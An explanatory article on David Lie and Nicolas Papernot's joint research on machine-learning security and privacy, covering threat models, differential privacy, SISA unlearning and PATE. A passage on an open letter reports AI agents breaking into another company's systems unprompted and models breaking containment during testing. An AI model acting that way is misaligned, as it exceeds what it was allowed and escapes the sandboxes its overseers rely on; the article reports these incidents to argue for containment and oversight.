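# David Lie's work with Nicolas Papernot on the security and privacy of machine learning

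## Who David Lie and Nicolas Papernot are, and what a threat model is

David Lie and Nicolas Papernot are computer security researchers at the University of Toronto. Since 2019 they have written papers together on the security and privacy of machine learning, which concerns how an attacker can manipulate a trained model or extract information from it. A model is a program with numerical parameters that an algorithm computes from examples, called training data. These examples may include private medical records or voice recordings, and traces of them can persist in the parameters. An attacker may also alter an input, without changing the parameters, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Their first joint paper, *Machine Unlearning*, deals with removing a person's data from a model after training. Later papers deal with altered audio and with a leak in a system designed to protect privacy.

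Lie came to the subject from operating systems and hardware. He received his first degree from the University of Toronto in 1998 and his doctorate from Stanford, where he worked on a processor design called XOM. His University of Toronto staff profile, *Lie, David*, describes XOM as an early precursor of ARM TrustZone and Intel SGX, which wall off part of a processor from the rest of the machine. On his home page, Lie says his research goal is to make computer systems "more secure and trustworthy", using methods from operating systems, computer architecture, networking and formal verification (proving that a design meets its specification). He was chief security architect of Enomaly, a Toronto start-up, in 2009–2010 and a visiting research scientist at Google in 2016–2017. He also holds a professorship in the Faculty of Law, to which he was appointed as his research was turning towards, in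 his words, "privacy, technology and policy". He has directed the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society since July 2024 and is a faculty affiliate of the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto.

Papernot has worked on machine learning from the start of his career. According to the Vector Institute's *Nicolas Papernot*, he earned his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University with Patrick McDaniel, spent a year at Google Brain, and is now an associate professor at Toronto, where he holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. His work on private machine learning won a best paper award in 2017 and an outstanding paper award in 2022 at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. The 2017 award was for PATE, a method in which many models vote on an answer and an algorithm adds noise to the vote counts. He co-founded a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, and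 he and Catherine Régis lead the research program at the Canadian AI Safety Institute, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come, scientists warn* (2026).

### The joint papers and their student authors

Lie keeps a full publication list, which holds five papers with Papernot. A sixth, on audio, is missing from it but stands in *Publications*, the list that Papernot's laboratory keeps. In order of date they are:

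- *Machine Unlearning*, which the eight co-authors released in 2019 and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2021. Lucas Bourtoule is the first author. It introduced SISA training, a way of limiting how much of a model must be retrained after a deletion.
- *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021), with Adelin Travers as first author.
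- *Accelerating Symbolic Analysis for Android Apps* (2021), by Mingyue Yang, Lie and Papernot.
- *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (NeurIPS 2022), with Jiaqi Wang as first author.
- *Exploring Strategies for Guiding Symbolic Analysis with Machine Learning Prediction* (2024), again by Yang, Lie and Papernot.
- *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), a short workshop paper by the same three.

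The collaboration continued after 2022, but its focus changed. The two papers on symbolic analysis use machine learning to help with a security task rather than to secure machine learning itself. In symbolic analysis, a tool examines software by treating a program's inputs as unknowns and solving for the values that would lead execution down a given path. The 2026 paper returns to attacks on models, in this case on methods for noticing that malicious software has drifted away from the examples used to train a detector.

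The two professors published with all three students, but that they supervised them together is only an inference from the joint authorship. In *All News*, Lie congratulated Jiaqi Wang on completing a master's degree in 2024, so Wang belonged to Lie's group. In an earlier post, Lie welcomed someone called Adelin, with no surname. This is very probably Travers, who also wrote two papers in 2021 with Papernot and without Lie. Yang, whom Lie calls Shirley in his posts, moved from a master's degree to a doctorate in his group and is the first author of three of the six joint papers. Those three papers span five years and have the two professors as Yang's only co-authors, which looks like joint supervision.

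### Threat models, and a program protected from its operating system

Security researchers use a threat model to state what a system is secure against, and a claim that the system is secure means little without one. The model specifies what the system protects, from whom, what the attacker can see and do, and which parts of the system the designer trusts. Trusting a component means assuming that it behaves as designed. If that assumption is false, the security guarantee fails, so designers try to trust as little of the system as possible.

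Lie's early work is a good example because it moved the operating system, a very large piece of software, out of the trusted part. On an ordinary computer the operating system allocates memory, loads programs and switches the processor between them, so it can read and change anything a program holds. Anyone who has taken over the operating system can do the same. Lie, Chandramohan Thekkath and Mark Horowitz stopped assuming that the operating system could be trusted in *Implementing an Untrusted Operating System on Trusted Hardware*, which won a best paper award in 2003 at SOSP, a leading conference on operating systems.

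Their system protects a program's code and data from being read or tampered with. The attacker is the operating system or whoever controls it, including the machine's owner. The attacker can read and overwrite main memory, interrupt the program at any time and inspect whatever the processor leaves behind. The only trusted component is the processor chip, XOM (short for execute-only memory).

Each chip contains a private key that never leaves it. A software vendor encrypts a program with a secret key, then encrypts that key so that only the chip can recover it. The chip decrypts the program internally, tags the program's values with an identifier, and prevents any program with a different identifier, including the operating system, from accessing them. Before sending a value to main memory, the chip encrypts it and attaches a keyed checksum so that later changes to the stored copy can be detected.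 When the operating system interrupts the program, the chip first encrypts the contents of the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. It uses a new key for each interruption because otherwise the operating system could restore an old, correctly encrypted set of registers and make the program repeat a step.

The operating system still decides when a program runs and where its memory goes, but it can't read the program's contents. No XOM chip existed, so Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz simulated one and modified IRIX, a commercial version of Unix, to run on it.

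This threat model does not cover two kinds of attack. The operating system can refuse to run the program, since nothing in the design guarantees availability. The addresses that the program reads and writes also remain visible, even though their contents do not, and these can reveal information. For example, when a program looks up a patient's record in a table, the addresses show which row it accessed. The design was never meant to prevent either attack, but a reader who skips the threat model will probably assume that it does.

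### Differential privacy

Sealed hardware hides data while a program computes on it, but doesn't limit what the program's output reveals. Suppose a program running on such hardware publishes the average salary of a ten-person department, $50,000, and then publishes the new average, $48,000, after one person resigns. The total has fallen from $500,000 to $432,000, so without breaking into the hardware, anyone who reads both averages can work out that the person who left earned $68,000.

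Differential privacy addresses this second problem. It limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Take an algorithm M that makes some random choices, and two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record. M is differentially private with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

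The probabilities come from the random choices inside M. If both parameters were zero, the output could not depend on any record, so it would be perfectly private but useless. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, adding or changing one record can multiply the probability of any result by at most about 1.105. δ allows a small additional probability outside that ratio, and designers usually set it well below one divided by the number of records.

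In a survey with an embarrassing yes-or-no question, each of 1,000 people gives the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes is therefore three times as likely to report yes as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero. If an observer initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a person's true answer is yes, seeing that person report yes can raise the estimate to 25 percent at most. The researcher can still estimate how many people in the whole group have yes as their true answer. If 400 do, about 300 of them will report yes, and so will about 150 of the other 600. The researcher subtracts the 250 yeses expected if everyone's true answer were no from the total of about 450, then doubles the remainder to get about 400.

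Repetition weakens the guarantee. If the same person answers twice, with fresh randomness each time, the two ratios multiply to 9 and ε doubles to about 2.2. An observer who sees yes both times raises their estimate from 10 percent to 50 percent. Users of differential privacy therefore speak of a privacy budget, a total ε that each release of information uses part of.

Accuracy depends heavily on whom the participants trust. When each person randomises at home, the estimate of 400 will typically be off by about 27 people. If they instead give their true answers to an honest collector, who counts them and adds random noise to the total, the typical error at the same ε is little more than one person. Both arrangements satisfy the same inequality, but they differ in the fourth part of the threat model, because the second fails entirely if the collector is dishonest or someone breaks into the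 collector's computer.

### Prochlo

Prochlo, a system Lie worked on at Google, is meant to narrow that gap and combines trusted hardware with data privacy. It collects reports from software on many people's machines, such as which settings people use or which errors they hit. Andrea Bittau, Úlfar Erlingsson, Lie and their co-authors presented it at SOSP in 2017 in *Prochlo: Strong Privacy for Analytics in the Crowd*. Data passes through three stages: encode, shuffle and analyse.

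An encoder on the user's machine trims the report, may randomise it as in the survey above, and encrypts it in two layers. A shuffler removes the outer layer, strips off identifying details such as network addresses and arrival times, and waits for a large batch. It uses a randomised threshold to discard any kind of report that too few people have sent, then puts the rest in random order. The analyser then removes the inner layer and sees the contents, but it can no longer connect a report with its sender. Each stage can add its own differential privacy, so a failure at one stage need not expose everything.

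All of this depends on the shuffler, and the company that wants the data may well run it. Bittau and colleagues addressed this by running the shuffler inside Intel's SGX, the commercial descendant of the idea behind XOM. SGX prevents the company's own operating system from reading the shuffler's memory and lets outsiders check which code the chip is running. But it leaves open the second gap in the XOM threat model, because an operator who watches the memory addresses can follow each record from its old position to its new one and undo the shuffle without decrypting anything. Prochlo therefore uses an algorithm, the Stash Shuffle, whose pattern of memory accesses reveals nothing about the final order.

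Prochlo also linked Lie to Papernot's area of research before the two published together. Erlingsson, one of its principal authors, has written papers with Papernot on differentially private deep learning.

### Public positions on AI security

Lie began his term as director in July 2024 with a post titled "Advancing AI Safety as Director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society". His largest AI project, "An End-to-End Approach to Safe and Secure AI Systems", was announced the same month. CSE, Canada's electronic intelligence agency, and NSERC (2024), the country's main funder of natural science, are paying $5.6 million for it over four years. The research is unclassified, according to NSERC (2024), and Lie has 18 co-applicants at Toronto, Concordia, Waterloo and York universities. The project aims to train models where reliable data is unavailable, to make models robust,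 fair and interpretable, and to write guidelines that help users of AI comply with regulation, according to the University of Toronto Department of Computer Science's *SRI Director David Lie and CS collaborators awarded $5.6 million*. Five of the collaborators are other researchers at the Schwartz Reisman Institute. Papernot is also affiliated with the institute, but that doesn't establish that he is one of the five.

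In May 2025 Lie attended a United Nations workshop in New York on responsible AI for peace and security, which the UN's disarmament office organised with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In *My thoughts after the United Nations Workshop on Responsible AI*, Lie (2025) wrote that the applications of AI go far beyond the current generation of language models and that many developments will come from combining it with robotics. He wanted engineering and science courses to include ethics, and pointed to a Toronto programme that does. He also called international coordination "critically important" and hoped the UN would help bring it about.

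Lie's next public text was an op-ed with the security writer Bruce Schneier, published in *The Globe and Mail* on April 14, 2026. It concerned Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic had judged too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. In the opening, which Schneier reproduces in *Essays Tagged "Globe and Mail"*, they say that Anthropic limited access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other vendors of critical infrastructure, and mention the "hair-raising anecdotes" that came with the announcement. The Schwartz Reisman Institute reprinted the piece as *The Mythos Question: Who Decides When AI Is Too Dangerous?* (Lie and Schneier, 2026).

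Papernot has proposed part of an answer. In June 2026 his laboratory showed that freely available models could drive a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between machines. In an interview that September, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Bresge, 2026), he argued that AI mostly exposes how weak existing security is. Many systems are protected just well enough that attacking them is not worth the effort, and AI reduces that effort. He therefore recommends stronger authentication and better protection of critical systems before any elaborate AI defence. He also wants models to be tested independently before release, with universities running the tests in contained environments and reporting what they find. Cryptography could in principle let a company prove facts about its model without revealing trade secrets, but Papernot considers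 it too expensive at scale for now, which leaves outsiders "relying on trust instead of proof".

A month later the two men took a position together in *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which had 420 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without any person telling them to, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had made similar disclosures about their own models. Lie wrote that he, Papernot and the security researcher Tom Ristenpart had been discussing the problem for some weeks, and the letter came out of those discussions. Lie explained that "the current situation with AI models breaking containment during testing was a concern", as Riehl (2026) reported in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for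 international AI regulator*.

The signatories want both research on alignment, which aims to make models act as intended, and stronger sandboxes, which are restricted environments that cut software off from everything outside. They do not choose between blaming these incidents on unpredictable models, which alignment research would address, and blaming them on companies that neglected standard practice, in which case stronger sandboxes would have prevented the damage. In the meantime, they ask organisations to keep models capable of cyberattacks disconnected from the internet by default. Since a disconnected model cannot do much of what people want from it, they also propose an international body to set standards for looser containment, under which what a model may do would depend on how well its developers can predict it. Organisations would have to report containment failures to this body,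 which would eventually make them public.

The letter's threat model reverses XOM's. XOM protects a program from the machine that runs it, whereas a sandbox protects the machine, and everyone connected to it, from the program. Here the program is a model whose actions its developers cannot reliably predict. The sandbox is now the trusted part, and it failed in the summer's incidents.

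## Deleting a person's data from a trained model

Machine unlearning became a research subject largely because of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, although *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that this reading is still open to debate. If the reading is right, a company could comply by training a new model without the person's data, but a company with a large model and a steady stream of requests could not afford to do that each time.

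### What counts as deletion

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard. Training involves chance, since the algorithm starts from random parameters and draws the records in random order, so the same data gives a different model on every run. The standard therefore concerns the distribution of models and not any single set of parameters. Let A be the training algorithm, U the unlearning algorithm, D the data of everyone else and d the data of the person who wants to leave. For every set E of possible models,

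Pr[U(A(D ∪ d), d) ∈ E] = Pr[A(D) ∈ E].

In words, training on the person's data and then unlearning it must give the same distribution of models as never having used it.

Deleting a person's data from a trained model is much harder than deleting a row from a database, because the row is stored in one place. A training record shifts many parameters slightly, and every later update starts from the shifted values. Nobody knows how to compute a single record's total effect on a large neural network, so nobody can subtract it.

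Unlearning has to remove all the influence of the few people who ask for deletion, but it can keep what the model learned from everyone else. Differential privacy does not meet this standard either. If ε is above zero, a record may still have some influence on the model, and if both ε and δ are zero, the model cannot learn from anyone's data.

A company can add a filter so that a model never prints someone's address, but this hides the output without changing the model's parameters.

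### How SISA training works

SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training prepares a model for later deletion requests. For example, Bourtoule and colleagues applied it to Purchase, a dataset of 250,000 shopping records, using 20 shards and 50 slices.

1. The provider splits the records at random into 20 shards of 12,500. Each record goes into one shard only.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange nothing during training, so a record can influence only one of them.
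3. It divides each shard into 50 slices of 250 records. It trains the shard's model on slice 1 and saves the parameters, continues on slices 1 and 2 together and saves them again, and so on until the model has trained on all 50.
4. To classify a new input, it asks all 20 models and returns the label with the most votes.

Suppose a customer whose record is in slice 30 of shard 7 asks for deletion. The provider removes the record, loads the parameters saved after slice 29, and repeats training stages 30 to 50. The newly saved parameters replace the 21 old sets that the record had influenced. The other 19 models were not trained on the record, so they stay as they are.

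Bourtoule and colleagues chose a simple vote over training an extra model to learn which of the 20 to rely on for a given input. The extra model would have its own training data, so a deletion might force the provider to retrain it too, and the gain in accuracy was too modest to justify this.

### What a deletion costs

Bourtoule and colleagues measure cost by the number of records the provider has to train on again, after checking on a workstation that training time grows in proportion to it. Suppose K requests arrive together and fall at random among S shards holding N records in total. One request misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all K miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^K. The provider retrains every other shard, minus the K deleted records, and the expected cost is

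N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K.

For Purchase, with N = 250,000, S = 20 and K = 8, this comes to about 84,000 records. Retraining a single large model would take 249,992, so sharding alone reduces the number of records by a factor of about 3.0. The reduction is well below a factor of 20 because eight requests hit between six and seven different shards on average. If a provider handled the requests one at a time, the relative saving would be larger, with about 100,000 records in total under SISA compared with two million for eight full retrainings.

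Slicing speeds up a single deletion by a factor of less than 1.5 on average. Each stage trains on all the slices so far, so later stages take more work, and every deletion repeats the last stage. If the deleted record is halfway through the shard, the provider skips half the stages but only about a quarter of the work. Averaged over all positions, the provider must redo 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the work, where R is the number of slices. As R grows, this share falls towards two thirds and the speed-up approaches 1.5. With 50 slices, the speed-up is about 1.48.

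The main result for Purchase is a speed-up of 4.63 for 8 requests, slightly more than 3.0 times 1.5. Bourtoule and colleagues do not show the calculation, but rounding probably explains the difference. They set the number of requests at 0.003 percent of the dataset, which is 7.5 for Purchase. The formula gives a speed-up of 3.13 for 7.5 requests, and an early version of the paper reports the same figure for sharding alone. Multiplying 3.13 by 1.48 gives 4.63. The same multiplication comes within about 0.01 of the published figure for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

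If so, both figures are a little too high. When two requests fall in the same shard, the provider has to restart from the earlier of the two slices, so slicing saves less than it does for a single request. Allowing for this, the expected gain is about 4.2 for 8 requests on Purchase and about 2.2 for 18 requests on SVHN.

### Results, and where the gain ends

All four results below use 20 shards of 50 slices each.

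| Dataset | Classes | Requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | 2 | 8 | 4.63 | under 2 points |
| SVHN | 10 | 18 | 2.45 | under 2 points |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | 4 | 8.01 | 16.7 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 39 | 1.36 | 19.45 points (top-5) |

Results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, are poor on both measures. The 39 requests affect about 17 of the 20 shards, so little retraining is avoided. (Multiplying the two formulas would give 1.7, not 1.36, so the 1.36 must come from somewhere else.) Accuracy falls because each model sees too few examples, about 64 photographs per class compared with some 3,000 on SVHN. Averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting votes recovered an average of 4.37 points of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

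Transfer learning recovers more of the lost accuracy. The provider starts every shard's model from one trained on public data and only adapts it to the private records. Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. With 10 shards, ordinary accuracy fell by about 4 points and top-5 accuracy by less than 1. CIFAR-100 is a different and easier task, so this does not show that transfer learning would recover the 19.45 points lost on ImageNet itself. The guarantee also doesn't cover the public data. Bourtoule and colleagues raise this objection to a rival method that pretrains on public data, but it applies equally to their own.

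The gain from sharding disappears once the number of deletion requests reaches about three times the number of shards. With 20 shards and 60 requests, the provider has to retrain on 95 percent of the records. More shards would raise the limit, but beyond 20 even the simple tasks lost more than 5 points of accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues reply that requests are rare in practice, citing a rate of around one in a million for people asking Google to remove search results about themselves. Their own tests assumed 30 times that rate. It is unclear whether people would ask to leave a medical or voice dataset as rarely as they ask a search engine to remove results.

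A provider that can predict who will request deletion can retrain less by grouping those people's data in a few small shards. In a simulation with three countries that differed in their sensitivity to privacy, this reduced retraining but lowered accuracy from 95.7 to 94.4 percent. The people most likely to request deletion may belong to groups for which models already perform poorly, and Bourtoule and colleagues warn that grouping their data could make predictions less fair.

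*Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to remove a whole class of images. Ordinary random sharding helps little here because every shard contains images from that class.

### Can a provider prove that it deleted anything?

SISA assumes that the provider is honest. Bourtoule and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a regulator could inspect the provider's code. Trusting the company that holds the data is a striking choice for a paper Lie co-wrote, since XOM did not trust the operating system because its owner might misuse it. The company also has a reason to cheat, because retraining costs money and the customer cannot see whether it happened.

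Two years later Papernot and Hengrui Jia, another co-author of *Machine Unlearning*, helped to show how serious this gap is. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) treats the provider as an attacker that wants to leave the model unchanged but convince an auditor that it has deleted a record.

1. On a common definition, a model has unlearned a record if training without the record could have produced its parameters.
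2. Neural networks usually learn in small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of records, works out how each would change the parameters, and applies the average change.
3. Different batches can give almost the same average.
4. An auditor who recomputes a step has to tolerate a small error, because computers round numbers differently.
5. The provider has the full log of its own training. For each batch that contained the record, it can look for a substitute batch without the record that gives the same step within the auditor's tolerance.

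The provider then holds a valid log of training without the record that ends in exactly the parameters the model already had. By the definition in the first premise, the model has unlearned the record even though nobody changed it. Thudi and colleagues call creating such a log forging. They conclude that neither the parameters nor the log can prove deletion, and that unlearning is a property of the procedure the provider actually ran.

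The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If single records give steps with variance σ², then the average step over a batch of b records has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a batch's step lies further than ε from the mean is at most σ²/(bε²). Here ε is the auditor's tolerance, not a privacy parameter. If batches are large enough, almost any batch can therefore replace any other.

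Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They took steps that had used a chosen record, tried random batches without it and kept the closest match. With batches of 1,000, the error was about one part in a million. It stayed below one in ten thousand even when the substitutes came from a pool of only 1,000 records. They tested only one network, and they acknowledge that a stricter auditor might catch this particular attack. For each record, forging takes one trial step per candidate batch in every pass through the data, while honest retraining on MNIST takes 60 steps per pass at that batch size. A cheat who tried more than 60 candidates would therefore do more work than an honest provider. On a dataset of millions, retraining would take more steps and the comparison would favour the cheat.

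SISA's guarantee is sound if the provider runs the algorithm, but a customer has no way to check that it did. The early version of *Machine Unlearning* required only a model that "could have" come from training without the record, and forging meets that definition trivially. The final version, which compares distributions, is harder to satisfy by forging because a forger chooses the substitute batches, while ordinary training draws them at random. But an auditor sees only one model and one log, which are not enough to establish a distribution.

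Thudi and colleagues look to verifiable computing, in which a machine produces a proof that it ran a given program on given data. They admit that this is not enough, since a provider could actually run the forged computation and obtain a valid proof, so an auditor would also need control over where the data came from. The computation these proofs require is another obstacle, one that Papernot still raised in 2026 about cryptographic proofs for AI models. Trusted hardware of the kind Lie worked on could attest that a machine ran SISA's code. This seems the natural way to combine the two men's research, but neither paper builds such a system.

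*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on retraining as "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a statistical test on the model's outputs. An auditor can run this test, but it provides evidence about what the model reveals, not about what the provider did.

### Requests that depend on what the model has revealed

Even an honest provider can fail the standard, because SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests are unrelated to how the records were divided among the shards. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) observe in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* that people may request deletion because of what a published model reveals about them, which depends on that division.

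In their artificial example, a dataset contains every record exactly twice, and the provider splits it at random into three shards. Each model memorises its shard and gives a blank answer for anything else. The majority vote is right about a record only if its two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two thirds of the time. Everyone whose record the system classifies correctly then asks for it to be deleted. The only records left are those with both copies in one shard. Only one model has memorised each of them, so the other two outvote it, and accuracy on the remaining records drops to zero. A provider that retrained from scratch would shuffle the records again and get about two thirds right. The two distributions are therefore very different, even though the provider followed SISA exactly.

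Gupta and colleagues then attacked real neural networks trained on three image datasets, in a setting where each shard's model was public. They guessed that each record belonged to the shard whose model was most confident about it, then deleted the records they had assigned to half of the shards. The models for those shards were less accurate than the others more often than would be expected by chance.

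The remedy is to hide which shard each record was assigned to. If the provider adds enough noise to the vote to make its answers differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training, the guarantee extends to requests of this kind. PATE also splits data among separate models, but it uses noise to protect the records themselves. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, and when the budget runs out, the provider has to retrain everything. Gupta and colleagues concede that their bounds are too loose to be useful in most realistic settings, but in their experiments, modest noise during training defeated the attack with a small loss of accuracy.

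Such requests can also be legitimate. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes Alice, who can watch how other people's deletions change the model before deciding whether to request deletion of her own data. Bob has to decide before the provider processes all the requests together and publishes a final model, which turns out to reproduce his personal information. Processing requests in a batch saves the provider money, but people can then discover that the model exposes their information only after they have had to decide.

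### Leaks from comparing two models

Deletion can also expose information about the person who asked for it. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who queries a model before and after a deletion and compares the answers. If the model's confidence about one patient's record changes, the record was probably in the training data. If the model concerns a disease, the attacker has then learned that the patient has it. Chen and colleagues trained a second model to recognise such changes, using practice models whose deletions they controlled.

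They scored the attack by AUC, the chance that it ranks a deleted record above one that the model never used, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against a decision tree that barely memorised its data, an ordinary attack on the original model alone scored about 0.5, while the attack using the models from both before and after the deletion scored 0.89. Even perfect unlearning does not prevent this attack, because the information lies in the difference between the two models, and the attacker already has the original model's answers.

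Chen and colleagues found three defences that work: returning only the label, flattening the confidence scores, and training with differential privacy. Returning only the highest score did not help. Unlearning removes a record's influence from the new model, and differential privacy complements it by limiting what the old model revealed.

*Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that deletion can also expose people whose data remains in the training set, because access to the models from before and after the deletion makes their records easier to identify. Its experiments covered only image classification.

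### Language models

SISA was designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and it transfers poorly to models that generate text. With 20 shards, every query has to run through 20 models. The ImageNet results also suggest that accuracy on a difficult task drops sharply when each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data.

Bogen and colleagues, including Papernot and his *Machine Unlearning* co-author Christopher Choquette-Choo, see a more basic problem. They class SISA-like methods as "structural removal", which gives the same guarantee as full retraining. Retraining removes particular documents from the training data, but it can't remove what the model infers from the documents that remain. A company could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from its training data and still have a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because the model generalises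 from everything else. Similarly, if many other people have written about someone, deleting the documents that person supplied would satisfy the definition in *Machine Unlearning* exactly, but the model might still answer questions about that person.

Companies therefore turn to suppression, such as filtering what a model prints. Bogen and colleagues object to using "unlearning" for both suppression and the removal of data's influence from a model. A request under European law to erase training data may have nothing to do with what the model prints, and a filter leaves the data's influence in place. Filters also miss some of the content they are meant to block, and they cannot control what a user later does with a harmless-looking answer. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever achieve full legal compliance on their own, so they want regulators to judge whether a company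 has made reasonable best efforts.

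## What differential privacy does not protect

PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) resembles SISA training in one respect: it divides the training data among separate models and has them vote. In PATE the division means that one person's record can change at most one vote, and random noise then hides a change of that size. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. It has five steps:

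1. The owner of the sensitive data splits it into separate parts, 250 in the main experiments, and trains a model called a teacher on each.
2. Given a new input, each teacher votes for a label. The vote histogram, which is the count of votes for each label, stays inside the system.
3. The system adds random noise to each count.
4. It returns the label with the highest noisy count and nothing else.
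5. The owner uses a limited number of these answers to label public data, trains a new model (the student) on that data, and publishes the student in place of the teachers.

Each answer from the teachers uses up part of the privacy budget, so they can answer only a limited number of queries. The student can answer any number of queries because it was trained only on public data and noisy labels.

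In *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018) improved the voting by switching to Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve and produces extreme values less often, and by having the system decline to answer when too few teachers agreed. In their accounting, an answer on which the teachers agree adds little privacy loss, since changing one vote would be unlikely to alter it. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2020) proved in *Quantifying Membership Privacy via Information Leakage* that more agreement also lowers the loss under a different measure of leakage. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compared a family of noise distributions on PATE and found Gaussian noise close to the best at returning the true winner.

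### How repeated answers reveal the votes

Wang, Schuster and colleagues (2022), including Lie and Papernot, examined what an attacker could learn by sending the teachers the same query many times. In the original design, outsiders query only the student, but their paper, *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth*, assumes that the attacker can query the teachers. This could happen if a company sold the teachers' answers through an online service. A later version of PATE, which Papernot co-wrote, also lets several organisations answer one another's queries directly. The attacker sees only the returned labels, but knows how many teachers there are and how much noise the system adds, which is public.

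Suppose 100 teachers choose between two labels and split 60 to 40, and the system adds noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count. The gap between the noisy counts is 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 40 × √2, or about 56.6. The gap is above zero about 64 percent of the time, and the leading label wins each time it is. An attacker can reverse this calculation. A label that wins 64 percent of the time under this noise must be about 20 votes ahead, so the split is 60 to 40. After 10,000 repeats, the attacker's estimate of the gap is typically off by less than one vote.

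Without noise, the answer would never vary, and the attacker would learn only which label won. Very little noise has almost the same effect. If the gap is 20 votes and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the losing label would win less than once in a trillion queries, and the attacker could infer from 10,000 identical answers only that the gap is probably more than about ten votes. Too much noise also hurts the attacker. With a standard deviation of 400, the two labels win almost equally often, and the typical error in the attacker's estimate of the gap after 10,000 repeats is about seven votes. The attacker does best when the standard deviation is about 9 for a gap of 20 votes, and this figure grows in proportion to the gap, so it is about 90 for 200 votes. When most teachers agree, adding noise to strengthen differential privacy can therefore make the votes easier to recover.

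The same method works with more than two labels. To calculate how often a label wins, the attacker takes each value that its noisy count could have, multiplies the probability of that value by the probability that all the other noisy counts are lower, and adds up the results. The attacker records how often each label comes back, then adjusts a guessed histogram until this calculation gives the same frequencies. Only the differences between the counts affect the result, so the attacker uses the number of teachers to set the total.

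### How well the attack worked

Wang and colleagues used vote histograms that Papernot's earlier project had released, from 250 teachers labelling the MNIST digits and the SVHN house numbers. They attacked 30 of the roughly 35,000 available histograms. For each dataset, they picked five at random from the third with the least agreement among the teachers, five from the middle third and five from the third with the most. Each reconstruction took hours of computing.

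In the main test, the noise had a standard deviation of 40, and the attacker repeated the query until the privacy budget ran out. The budgets were 1.97 for MNIST and 4.96 for SVHN, taken from the 2018 version of PATE. The mean error was 0.11 on MNIST and 0.05 on SVHN, so the attacker assigned about 28 and 13 of the 250 votes, respectively, to the wrong label.

For comparison, an attacker who knew only the winning label and guessed that all 250 teachers had chosen it would have a mean error of 0.28 on the same MNIST histograms and 0.11 on the SVHN ones. Repeating the query removed more than half of that error. The guess is already good on SVHN because the teachers were unanimous in five of the 15 cases.

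Separate runs allowed 10,000 queries regardless of the privacy loss, with noise standard deviations from 40 to 100. Errors were often as low as 0.03. They tended to fall as the noise increased, because more answers then differ from the winner, which gives the attacker something to measure. In the unanimous SVHN cases, fewer than one answer in 10,000 would differ at a standard deviation of 40, but about a fifth would at 100.

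These runs cost between about 1 and 12 in privacy budget. Wang and colleagues consider that plausible because earlier systems accepted budgets of around 8. But Wang (2024), in a master's thesis with the same main title, plots the costs for MNIST on a scale that starts at about 6, roughly three times the budget in the main test. The lowest errors on MNIST therefore come from an attacker whom the stricter system would have cut off. (The thesis also names both Papernot and Lie as supervisors, which confirms for Wang what joint authorship only suggested.)

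Another test used a single SVHN histogram and extreme noise levels. The error was highest when the noise was almost zero, fell as the noise increased, and rose again at a standard deviation of 400. The high error at near-zero noise is partly a fault of the reconstruction method. In this histogram 243 of the 250 teachers agreed, so the crude guess would have had an error of less than 0.03. Noise still helps an attacker, because answers that never vary cannot reveal the losing labels' counts, but this test exaggerates how much it helps.

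### The person in the training data and the person in the query

When a hospital uses PATE, differential privacy protects a former patient whose record helped to train a teacher, but not a new patient whose record a doctor submits as a query. The definition compares the answers produced from two training sets that differ in one record. The new patient's query is the same for both sets, so the definition does not limit what the answers reveal about it.

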